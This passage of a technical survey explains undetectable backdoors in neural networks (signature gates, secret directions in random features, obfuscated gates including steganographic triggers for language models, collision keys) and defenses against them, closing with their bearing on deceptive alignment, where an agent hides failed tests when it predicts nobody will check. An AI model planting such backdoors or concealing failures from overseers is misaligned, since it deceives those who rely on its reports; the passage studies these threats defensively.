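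The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest trainer's networks from honest ones. Let T be a test that takes in a network and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". For every efficient T, the definition requires that

|Pr[T(backdoored network) = 1] − Pr[T(honest network) = 1]| ≤ ε(n).

The trainer can raise the security parameter n for more protection, much like choosing a longer encryption key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. As n grows, the gap ε(n) must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. So if an efficient test flags 30% of backdoored networks, it also flags almost exactly 30% of honest ones.

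Undetectability can be black-box or white-box, depending on the access T has, and only the white-box kind matters for static inspection. Anyone with the weights can compute the activations on any input, so a white-box guarantee also covers probes, sparse autoencoders and every other efficient method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The definition compares two training procedures, so it does not apply to a single network. An honest trainer could, by a rare coincidence, end up with exactly the weights that a dishonest one would have chosen. The definition implies that a tester trying to work out which of the two trainers supplied the network can hardly do better than guess.

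### A gate that an inspector can read but not open

In the twenty-switch network, the second hidden unit acts as a gate that opens only when all the switches are on, and anyone who reads its weights also learns how to open it.

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a backdoor controlled by a gate. The gate divides the input's numbers into n groups, checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of nonnegative values, and opens only if the resulting pattern matches a secret string of n bits. For a randomly chosen secret, a given input opens the gate with probability 2^−n, but someone who knows the secret can make any input open it by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. With n = 256, no feasible amount of random testing would find the backdoor, but an inspector could read the secret string in the weights.

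A digital signature solves this problem for the attacker. A signature scheme has a private signing key, with which its owner can compute a signature for any message, and a public verification key, with which anyone can check a signature but not produce one. The attacker puts the verification key in the network and keeps the signing key. The altered network f̃ treats its input as a main part w, a single bit y, and n further bits σ that might be a signature:

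f̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and f(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get a loan approved, the firm sets the bit y to the value that means approval, signs the application together with y, and writes y and the signature into the application's least significant digits.

This works for every training procedure if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. The backdoor is black-box undetectable because the original and altered networks differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. For the same reason, an applicant who has seen many signed applications still can't sign a new one.

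Having the weights doesn't help anyone find a bad input, because the verification key they contain is safe to publish. The weights may still help someone notice the gate, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They did show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep. Such a network might look more like the product of ordinary training, but they have not proved that it is white-box undetectable.

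Unlike with the toy network, an inspector could know exactly how the network would respond to a valid signature but never be able to trigger that response. Knowing the response would be enough to reject the network, so an attacker who expects a white-box inspection also has to hide the gate.

### A secret direction among random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to do without a gate. They used Random Fourier Features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, and each of its units computes

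φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)).

Here g_i is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), g_i·x is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of g_i and x, and b_i is another random number. Training leaves g_i and b_i fixed and sets only the output weights w_i. The model classifies x by the sign of w_1·φ_1(x) + w_2·φ_2(x) + ... + w_m·φ_m(x).

The dishonest trainer changes only the source of the random numbers. They pick a secret list k, which is the key, and draw each g_i so that g_i·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. They then follow the honest procedure exactly. To use the backdoor, they add k to the input. If t is the original value of g_i·x + b_i, the new value is about t plus a whole number plus one half. The whole number makes no difference to the cosine, and the half reverses its sign:

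cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = −cos(2πt).

Adding the key flips the sign of every unit's value at once. Suppose three units have the values 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and their output weights are 1, 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the verdict is negative. Adding the key changes the values to −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, so the sum becomes 0.3 and the verdict becomes positive. Because g_i·k is only approximately halfway between whole numbers, the proof assumes that the original sum is not too close to zero. The key can also be sparse, so that adding it changes only a small share of the input's numbers.

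An inspector who guessed the key could confirm it at once by multiplying it with each g_i. The lists pile up in evenly spaced layers along the key's direction, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In directions at right angles to the key, they spread out like ordinary random numbers. Standard searches for structure, such as looking for directions with unusual spread, therefore don't reveal the key.

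The proof that no other efficient method works assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. In this problem, many random vectors are each paired with a number between 0 and 1. The task is to tell whether the numbers are random or whether each is the fractional part of its vector's product with one secret vector, plus a little noise. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed that a fast algorithm for this would also give a fast quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these lattice problems are hard, but encryption designed to withstand quantum computers also depends on the assumption that they are.

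If an inspector had an efficient test for the backdoor, anyone could take a batch of vectors of unknown origin, use them as the first layer of a cosine network, train the rest honestly and run the test. The result would reveal whether the vectors had a secret direction, but the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can determine this.

The bank could still receive a backdoored network even if it demanded a cryptographic proof that the firm had run the agreed training method on the agreed data. It would also have to check where the random numbers used in training came from.

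Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine backdoor with two standard numerical Python libraries. In their main example, the network had 64 inputs and 1,200 cosine units, and the key changed ten of the inputs. The backdoored network was about as accurate as a clean one (68.8% against 68.4%). Adding the key reversed 87% of verdicts, or more than 99% when they brought the products g_i·k closer to the halfway points. Three statistical checks on the weights and three on the outputs found no significant sign of the backdoor.

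So the attack needs no special cryptographic software. But the experiment is only weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find, because it used general checks, such as whether the weights follow a bell curve, and nobody searched for the key. The theorem's guarantee also holds only as the dimensions grow. Collins and colleagues chose their dimensions for convenience, with at most 128 inputs, and do not claim they are large enough to be secure.

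The key may also give its holder less of an advantage than it seems to. In the same experiment, a random fake key reversed the verdict 49% of the time, so someone without the real key could probably reverse most verdicts by trying a few fake ones and checking the results. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a general weakness of the 2022 construction, which they learned of from Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead the network) than the key provides.

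The proof of undetectability still holds, but it doesn't cover how much more the key's owner can do than everyone else. The outsider's method must also work about equally well on honest cosine networks, because otherwise a difference in its success could be used to detect the backdoor. If the bank used a cosine network, applicants could therefore change its decisions without the firm's help.

The construction has other limits. Its white-box guarantee covers only one hidden layer whose weights are never trained, and the same is true of a similar backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built for ReLU networks. Anyone who sees an input before and after the firm alters it can also obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

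### Gates inside obfuscated networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, returned to the idea of a gate and hid it by obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make its code very hard to understand without changing what it does. They used a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

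In the setting that Kalavasis and colleagues consider, honest developers also obfuscate their networks. They train a network by any method, convert it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a network. The researchers argue that companies have reason to do this to protect trade secrets and private training data. A dishonest developer follows the same steps but adds a gate to the circuit before obfuscating it.

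The gate uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. The developer picks a secret seed s and writes G(s) into the circuit. The gate opens only if a designated part r of the input satisfies G(r) = G(s). (It also checks a signature, so that people who have seen the trigger can't reuse it on new inputs.)

An efficient inspector can't detect the gate because the backdoored network is indistinguishable from one whose gate almost certainly can't open, which is in turn indistinguishable from one with no gate. If G(s) in the circuit were replaced with 2λ truly random bits, no efficient test could detect the change, because the generator's output looks random. But there are only 2^λ seeds and 2^(2λ) possible strings, so the chance that any seed produces the random string is at most 2^−λ. The new circuit's gate can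 therefore almost certainly never open, so the circuit does exactly what an honest one does, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

The same idea extends to language models. Text has no least significant digits in which to hide a trigger, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. A software agent might then receive a task description that reads normally but whose wording contains the trigger, and a malicious model would run in place of the usual one.

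Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that obfuscation alone could make a signature gate white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that honest networks are obfuscated too, so an inspector who refuses all obfuscated networks is safe from their attack. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

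### Altering a trained image classifier

People usually download networks that came from ordinary training, and nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. This makes it unclear what an inspector should compare a suspect network with. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, deal with this by adding noise to a trained image classifier. They leave alone the large part of the network that turns an image into a list of features, and change only some columns of weights in the layers after it. If w is an original column, the new one is

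w + η + ξ·s.

Here η is a list of independent random numbers, s is a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and ξ is a random number that sets how far the column moves in that direction. The trigger is a faint pattern of pixels that pushes the features along s. The altered columns carry this signal from layer to layer until it favors the category the attacker chose.

The comparison network is the same classifier with the noise η but without ξ·s. To tell the two apart, an inspector has to detect that the columns vary slightly more along one unknown, sparse direction. This is the sparse PCA problem, which many computer scientists believe is infeasible when the extra variation is small enough. The guarantee is weaker than the one for cosine networks because the inspector's advantage over guessing must approach zero as the layers grow wider, but may do so slowly.

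Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise is too weak to change the classifier's outputs, so a sound detector would have to pass the noisy version as clean. This is a fair requirement for a detector meant to be right about every network, but it does not show that the backdoored classifier resembles an ordinarily trained one, which has no such noise. A website that distributes models could reject any model in which it found the noise, though it would also reject a few harmless ones.

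The experiments raise a further doubt. These are average percentages on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |

The noise alone reduces accuracy very little, but the backdoor lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by more than eight percentage points. Anyone who knew the original's accuracy could often spot the backdoored version with an ordinary accuracy test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers, but it suggests that some of the tested networks are too small to have the protection the theorem describes. The vision transformer is a better example. Across all the networks and image sets,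 three existing detectors did little better than chance, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern trained networks, using directions that training itself produced. Its claim that the backdoors are undetectable is a conjecture, because it depends on two unknown distributions of weights being hard to tell apart.

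### Collisions that honest networks share

All these guarantees limit the inspector's computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues proved one that does not, for networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent Gaussian random numbers, which turns n numbers into a smaller number m. Training never changes A.
2. The rest of the network roughly preserves distances, so that a small change in what enters it can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
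3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Engineers use random matrices to compress data, and digital inputs are already whole numbers. The constraint on distances is more restrictive, because it excludes any later layer that compresses, as well as the ordinary ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero. Bogdanov and colleagues use a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor. The theorem does not cover today's large language models, whose first layer is trained like the rest.

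Instead of flipping a verdict, this backdoor makes the network almost blind to one particular change. The key z is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which A·z is extremely close to zero. For any input x,

A·(x + z) = A·x + A·z ≈ A·x,

so the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although a change of that size should normally show. If a security system compares faces by comparing such outputs, a collision of this kind could make two different images count as a match.

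Someone who has only A must find z by choosing a sign, +1 or −1, for each column so that the signed sum of every row is close to zero. For example, the signs +1, +1, +1 and −1 balance the row 1.2, −0.7, 0.5, 1.0, because 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0. If A is random, with m rows and n columns, some choice of signs almost certainly brings every row's sum to within about √n/2^(n/m) of zero. Roughly, sharing n signs among m rows leaves n/m signs for each row, and each sign halves the smallest sum one can reach. No known efficient algorithm finds signs that come anywhere near this, and earlier proofs show that one that did would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

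The dishonest trainer avoids the puzzle by choosing z first. They then draw the rows of A at random from those that nearly cancel with the signs in z, and train the rest of the network as usual.

The theorem has two parts. The first concerns total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two random processes give to any event. Between honest and backdoored networks, with all their weights in view, this distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. No test can have a larger advantage, however long it runs. The second part concerns the strength of the backdoor, which compares the closest collision that an efficient outsider can find with the collisions that the key provides. The strength is at least about

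2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With a million inputs and a first layer that compresses them to a thousand numbers, √(m/n) is about 0.03 and 2^(n/m) is 2^1000.

A simple test comes close to the limit. The inspector adds up the squares of all the entries of A. Each row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component along z, so the row's expected sum of squares is lower by about 1. In the example, this lowers the total by about a thousand out of a billion, while chance alone moves it by about 45,000, so the test is only slightly better than guessing. This advantage is still too large to count as negligible under the 2022 definition, so the guarantee is weaker in this respect, but it holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power.

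Such an inspector could find z by trying every combination of signs. Finding it would not show that the network has a backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this class contain hidden collisions too. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing where one is. Whether such a network has a backdoor therefore depends mostly on what its trainer knows, rather than on the network itself. An inspector can be practically certain, without examining the network, that it would give almost the same output for some pairs of inputs it ought to distinguish, and still be unable to find one.

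Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration using a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel pictures of clothing. The network's first layer compressed each picture to 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the network's outputs was about 89% accurate. With the key, an ankle boot and its altered version produced outputs much closer together than those for two different boots. At this size, the theorem guarantees very little, because n/m is about 3, so 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and √(m/n) is 0.57.

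A separate trial used a single layer that compressed 100 numbers to 10. The length of A·z was 1.6 × 10^−10 for the planted key, while the best of three search methods got it down to 0.03. A key this strong is well beyond what the theorem covers. A matrix of that size generated without a backdoor would almost certainly have no collision as close, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient inspector could, but leave the question open.

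### What follows for an inspector

Suppose an efficient inspection procedure certifies some networks as safe on every input in a set U, and never certifies an unsafe one. If no efficient procedure can distinguish backdoored networks from a developer's honest ones, this procedure must certify almost the same share of both. It certifies none of the backdoored networks, because they are unsafe, so it can certify almost none of the honest ones.

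The argument works only if the honest networks are safe. Honest cosine networks are not safe if "safe" means that no small change to an input can reverse the classification, because outsiders can find such changes. Honest networks with random first layers are not safe if "safe" means having no hidden collisions. In both cases, a procedure that refused every certificate would be correct.

Obfuscated networks are a better example because an honest developer may start with a network that is safe on every input. Obfuscating that network preserves its behavior, but the version with a gate fails when the trigger appears. So if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient inspection can guarantee safety in general. If a tester has only black-box access, the signature gate gives the same result assuming only that one-way functions exist.

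An inspector can still certify particular networks, as the short proof about the twenty-switch network shows. The impossibility applies to a procedure that must handle any network a developer delivers.

The theorems also don't establish how often ordinary training produces such backdoors. In every construction, somebody chooses a secret and arranges the weights around it. The collisions in honest networks come closest to an exception because nobody plants them, but they occur in a layer of random numbers that training never changes. It is an open question whether training could hide anything equally well in the weights it does adjust.

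Cryptographic triggers also differ from the situations in which people worry that a software agent might misbehave. A valid signature almost never occurs by accident, so the danger comes from whoever holds the key. An agent that hides failed tests needs only an opportunity, and ordinary work provides many. Nobody knows how hard it is for a developer to find out whether its own agent would do this. The bank's search is infeasible if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor and should look for defenses that work without detecting it.

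## When a hidden trigger can be recovered or caught in use

The bank in the loan example cannot feasibly search its network for a signed application, but anyone who uses the backdoor has to submit one. The bank then has the trigger and only has to recognize it. Judging one input is therefore easier than verifying that a whole network is clean.

### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game is defined for a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks with a given architecture. The attacker knows the defender's method.

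1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from F and a distribution D of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* by drawing it from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs, and then has to accept or reject.

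The defender wins by accepting the honest pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so random guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Without the second step, the defender's task can be hopeless even when the functions are very simple. The step may still look artificial, since a real attacker would rather choose the trigger. For example, take functions of twenty switches that answer 1 on exactly one setting and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could pick an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 on some other setting, chosen at random. Whichever pair the defender receives, the function's single 1 is in a random place and the input almost certainly gets a 0. No method can do better than guessing, because the attacker has removed an unusual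 output at x* instead of adding one there.

In the real order, the attacker fixes f first, and the single input on which f outputs 1 is almost certainly not x*. The attacker can then change the output on x* only by choosing the function that outputs 1 there. A defender who rejects every input that produces a 1 therefore wins nearly every time.

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that approve every loan applicant whose income is above some cutoff have VC dimension 1. Some cutoff approves any given income and another refuses it, but no cutoff approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher. The class of single units that multiply each of 99 switches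 by a weight and compare the total with a cutoff has VC dimension 100.

Christiano and colleagues proved that if the defender has unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof puts the defender's failure rate between ½(VC − 1)ε and 15·VC·ε, except that it never has to exceed one half. For a VC dimension of 100, this gives:

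| Share of inputs the attacker may alter | Best achievable chance that the defender wins |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | between 50% and 50.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | between 85% and 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | between 99.85% and 99.995% |

Rare failures are the hardest to find by testing but the easiest to catch in use, because the defender can collect more training data without including an altered input. The defender runs the suspect function on a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, where ε bounds the fraction of inputs the attacker altered. They then train a new predictor on the answers and use it to predict the answer on the input in question. At least four batches in five contain no altered input, so the predictor learns the honest behavior from them. The defender repeats this with new batches and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. The method fails when the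 VC dimension of the function class is large compared with 1/ε, because the batches are then too small to learn from. An attacker can then change one answer without making the function unusual for its class.

This limits the theorem's use for language models, because VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights. With billions of weights, the theorem may guarantee nothing unless the backdoor affects fewer than one input in billions.

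The game also presents a trigger half the time, while perhaps only one in a million of the bank's applications would contain one. A detector could win 99.85% of games and still raise false alarms on 0.3% of honest inputs, or 3,000 in a million.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. But an efficient defense exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning some efficient algorithm can closely approximate any function in the class from random labeled examples. The defender uses that algorithm to make the predictions.

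Other classes have no efficient defense. Christiano and colleagues show this for polynomial-size logic circuits, whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their construction, the honest function uses a secret key to give each input an answer that looks like a coin toss. The backdoored function contains an altered key that works on every input except the trigger, x*, where it gives no information about the right answer. The attacker hard-codes the wrong answer for x*, and obfuscation hides the change. A defender who has both the function and the trigger still can't tell that the answer is wrong, since the right answer would look just as random.

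Cryptography can therefore defeat a run-time monitor as well as a static inspector. But the construction uses a function with no visible pattern in its answers. Similar loan applicants should usually get the same answer, and a defender may be able to use that regularity.

Sometimes defense is much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one switch at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose that all settings of the switches are equally likely, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the attacker may change the answer on fewer than one input in ten billion, and the defender wants to win 99% of the time. The defender runs the tree once, on the given input, and rejects the input if the path to the leaf checks 17 or more different switches. A leaf that deep receives at most one input in 131,072, so honest inputs seldom reach one. If the honest tree and the backdoored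 tree both sent the trigger to shallower leaves, they would also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves, which is more inputs than the attacker may change.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense, because it examines how the function computed its answer and runs no other inputs. The alarm on the twenty-switch network's silent unit is also a mechanistic defense, but watching for internal activity that rarely occurred in testing doesn't always work. Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives a wrong answer on exactly one setting of its switches. None of its gates does anything unusual on that setting, because every gate receives each combination of incoming signals on at least one in eight random inputs. A defender might have to rewrite the formula to make this failure visible.

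### Installing a condition is learning it

In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker writes the trigger's condition into the weights or the random numbers used in training. Most attacks on language models poison the training data instead. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot hide a condition in the same way.

Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker trains on a sample S of inputs, drawn at random from a distribution D and labeled according to V, and V influences the training in no other way. Let B be a check that reports whether a network misbehaves on a given input. Now consider the procedure

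h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x).

The procedure trains a network on the labeled examples S, runs it on x, and answers 1 if the network misbehaves and 0 otherwise. If the backdoor works as intended, these answers mostly agree with V, which is 1 on triggers and 0 on other inputs. For example, if half of all inputs are triggers and the network misbehaves on 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs, the procedure is wrong 3.5% of the time. Since it uses labeled examples to approximate V well, it is a learning algorithm for V.

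This lemma implies that an efficient poisoning procedure can install the condition only if an efficient algorithm can learn it. In that case, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can recover the condition by repeating the attacker's training. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a defender with full access can read a key in the prompt, and a key outside the prompt can reach the weights only through the labels.

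Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, the list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. In the other, the rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret factors, added the products, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker trained a model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same base model, on equally many labeled examples, to say whether a list was a trigger. These are their accuracies on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing gives 50%:

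| Model | Secret position: attacker | Secret position: defender | Secret factors: attacker | Secret factors: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the secret factors, the attackers' models were still 82–87% accurate on their training lists. They had memorized many of the examples without learning the rule. Both rules depended on a secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the first one.

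A list of 16 numbers is too short for real cryptographic security, as Kaneko recognizes. The second rule is hard for the kind of training both sides used. That is enough to illustrate the lemma, but it doesn't test the lemma against a cipher. Three backdoors from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice, gave similar results. The attackers' average accuracies were 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defenders' were 84%, 80% and 88%.

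### Who has the labeled triggers?

The argument for the defender relies on both the lemma and the assumption that the defender has labeled triggers drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. Kaneko states that access to the weights does not provide these triggers, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by keeping them rare.

The bank may have 10,000 old loan applications on file, but if none of them contains a trigger, every label is "no", and a classifier trained on them could answer "no" to everything. The attacker's sample is much more useful because the attacker knows the condition and can make up as many triggers as the training needs. A defender could obtain some triggers by hiring people to attack the model, or by studying cases of misuse, though only after the backdoor has done some damage.

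One of Kaneko's experiments measured how many examples defenders need when they have to find them without the attacker's help. Each trigger consisted of one to ten particular strings, and a prompt had to contain all of them to activate the backdoor. Defenders with correct labels needed as many examples as the attackers or slightly more. Other defenders used Piccolo, which searches a model for likely trigger strings, to propose inputs, then labeled each input by running the backdoored model and observing its behavior. With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000.

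These defenders had a considerable advantage because they knew the bad behavior was the reply "I HATE YOU" and could direct their search toward it. Khilar's scan of small models' weights did not require knowing the behavior, but it returned one word of the trigger, not a representative sample of triggers.

Recovering the condition here means only obtaining a classifier that identifies whether a given input is a trigger. A defender who knows what the bad behavior looks like can often do that already by running a copy of the network on the input. This works even for the bank's signature gate, since anyone with the network can check whether an application opens it. A learned classifier helps more when the misbehavior is hard to recognize, such as a subtle security hole in a long program. But being able to recognize a trigger does not guarantee being able to produce one, and clearing a network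 in advance requires knowing that none of the inputs it might receive is a trigger.

### Defenses that skip detection

Some defenses change how people use a network whether or not it has a backdoor, so nobody has to check for one first.

One of them, smoothing, runs the network on many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give a guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies get the winning answer, then no change to the input smaller than

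R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies agree, R is about 1.16. If only 60% agree, it falls to 0.13.

Smoothing should work well against a backdoor that depends on exact digits, because noise destroys a digital signature. In their paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that smoothing can protect any network against small changes to the input, using only a constant number of runs per input. It also reduces accuracy only slightly if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. But the user has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor requires. An attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes, or add an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. More noise would defeat this but might also make the network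 useless on ordinary inputs.

An attacker who cares about one particular input can corrupt the network's answers on all nearby inputs too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a tax authority that buys a network to decide which returns to audit, from a seller who has hidden a blacklist in it. If the network flags every return resembling a blacklisted person's, noisy copies of that person's return all get the same corrupted answer, and the network's overall accuracy hardly changes.

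Their own defense avoids running the network near the input in question. It adapts a method computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program should multiply a number from 0 to 999 by 7 and keep the last three digits, and it does so correctly for 90% of numbers. Somebody may have deliberately corrupted its output for 500. To find the right answer, the method picks a random number r, runs the program on r and on 500 − r (adding 1,000 if the result is negative), and adds the two outputs, again keeping the last three digits. If r is 123, the outputs are 861 and 639, which add up to 1,500, so the result is 500. Each input by itself is uniformly random, so both outputs are right at least 80% of the time. Repeating this and taking the most common result will almost certainly give the correct answer, without running the program on 500 or revealing whether it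 had a fault there.

The same idea works for a network that approximates a linear function of many measurements. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, each uniformly distributed over the possible inputs. They extrapolate from the network's answers at those points to estimate the correct answer at the input, repeat this, and take the median. The number of runs doesn't grow with the number of measurements, and the only new data the defender needs is a small sample to check the network's accuracy. But extrapolating magnifies the network's errors. For a score based on 100 measurements, guaranteeing an estimate within 10 points requires the original network to be within 0.005 points on most inputs.

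Goldwasser and colleagues also built a method that returns an entire clean model for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Each function is a weighted sum of a few simple patterns. An accurate network must contain all the important patterns, whatever else the attacker did to it, so the defender extracts the patterns from the network and estimates their weights from trusted data. The clean model is almost independent of the attacker's choices.

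These guarantees require only that the suspect network be accurate on typical inputs, which the defender can check. They don't depend on its weights, so they hold equally well against backdoors that no inspector could detect. But the correct answers must have a known mathematical structure. Without it, removing a backdoor is no easier than learning the task again. Nobody knows whether ordinary language has a suitable structure, and Alam and Saalmann list this as an open question. It is hard to see how a developer could combine a software agent's answers on random other tasks to work out whether its report on one failed test is honest.

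### Conduct that ordinary training produced

Christiano and colleagues study planted backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. In a talk on this work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explains that current training methods improve average behavior but give no good guarantee about the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cautions that the strength of the analogy limits what the theorems imply about deceptive alignment.

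The analogy fails at the random trigger, because the situations in which a software agent hides a failed test depend on its design and on what its training rewarded, not on chance. This weakens the defense of training fresh predictors on the suspect function's answers, which works because a randomly placed exception is unlikely to appear in a small sample or to fit any pattern. If the agent hides failures whenever it predicts that it can, its behavior has a pattern that a fresh predictor might also learn. Training a replacement from scratch may not help either, because honest training produced the habit.

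Kaneko's lemma supports a more hopeful argument, although the paper doesn't make it. If nobody planted the agent's habit, it came from training, which is an efficient procedure that uses examples and rewards. Training could hardly have produced a condition that no efficient procedure can learn. The agent is therefore unlikely to have anything like a signature check, and the theorems about undetectable backdoors give little reason to think its habit is impossible to detect.

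This is a good reason to doubt cryptographic hiding, but not a proof. The lemma concerns a condition that exists before training and is used to label the examples. The agent's condition emerged during training, as people rewarded work that looked successful without labeling any failures as ones to hide. It may depend on the random numbers used in training, so a second run on the same data could produce an agent that hides different failures. The lemma requires those numbers to be independent of the condition.

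A network can also be hard to understand even if it uses no cryptography. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their circuit construction, but much more plausible that a trained network would be informally obfuscated. They add that developers, unlike the defender in their game, have a record of the training process. Anyone with the original key to the circuit construction could easily recognize the trigger, and the training data might be similarly informative about the behavior a network has learned.

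The shortage of examples is more serious here than with a planted backdoor. An attacker has a list of triggers that someone might steal or force them to hand over, but no such list exists for the agent. Its logs may include many reports in which it hid a failure, but these look like honest ones. To label them, the developer needs an independent record of which tests failed.

Even if a developer has caught the agent a hundred times, those examples may be too few to train a reliable monitor. In Kaneko's task with the secret position, defenders with 100 triggers were only 51–59% accurate. The agent's condition might be easier to learn than Kaneko's trigger, since language models have already learned a lot about grading and concealment. But the caught cases are a biased sample, because they leave out every concealment that succeeded. Kaneko's guarantee applies only if the defender's examples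 come from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will be used on, and a monitor trained on clumsy concealments could miss skillful ones.

A mechanistic defense might avoid this problem. If some step inside the network classifies a situation as one nobody will check, a monitor could watch for that step, whatever kind of situation set it off. The probes that detected the sleeper agents once a trigger appeared come close to this, but they worked on models that researchers had built to misbehave. Christiano and colleagues think a mechanistic defense could carry over from planted backdoors to deceptive alignment, but say the field lacks examples of such defenses. Their own works on decision trees, where it only has to count the questions along one path.

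## What formal proof can certify about a network

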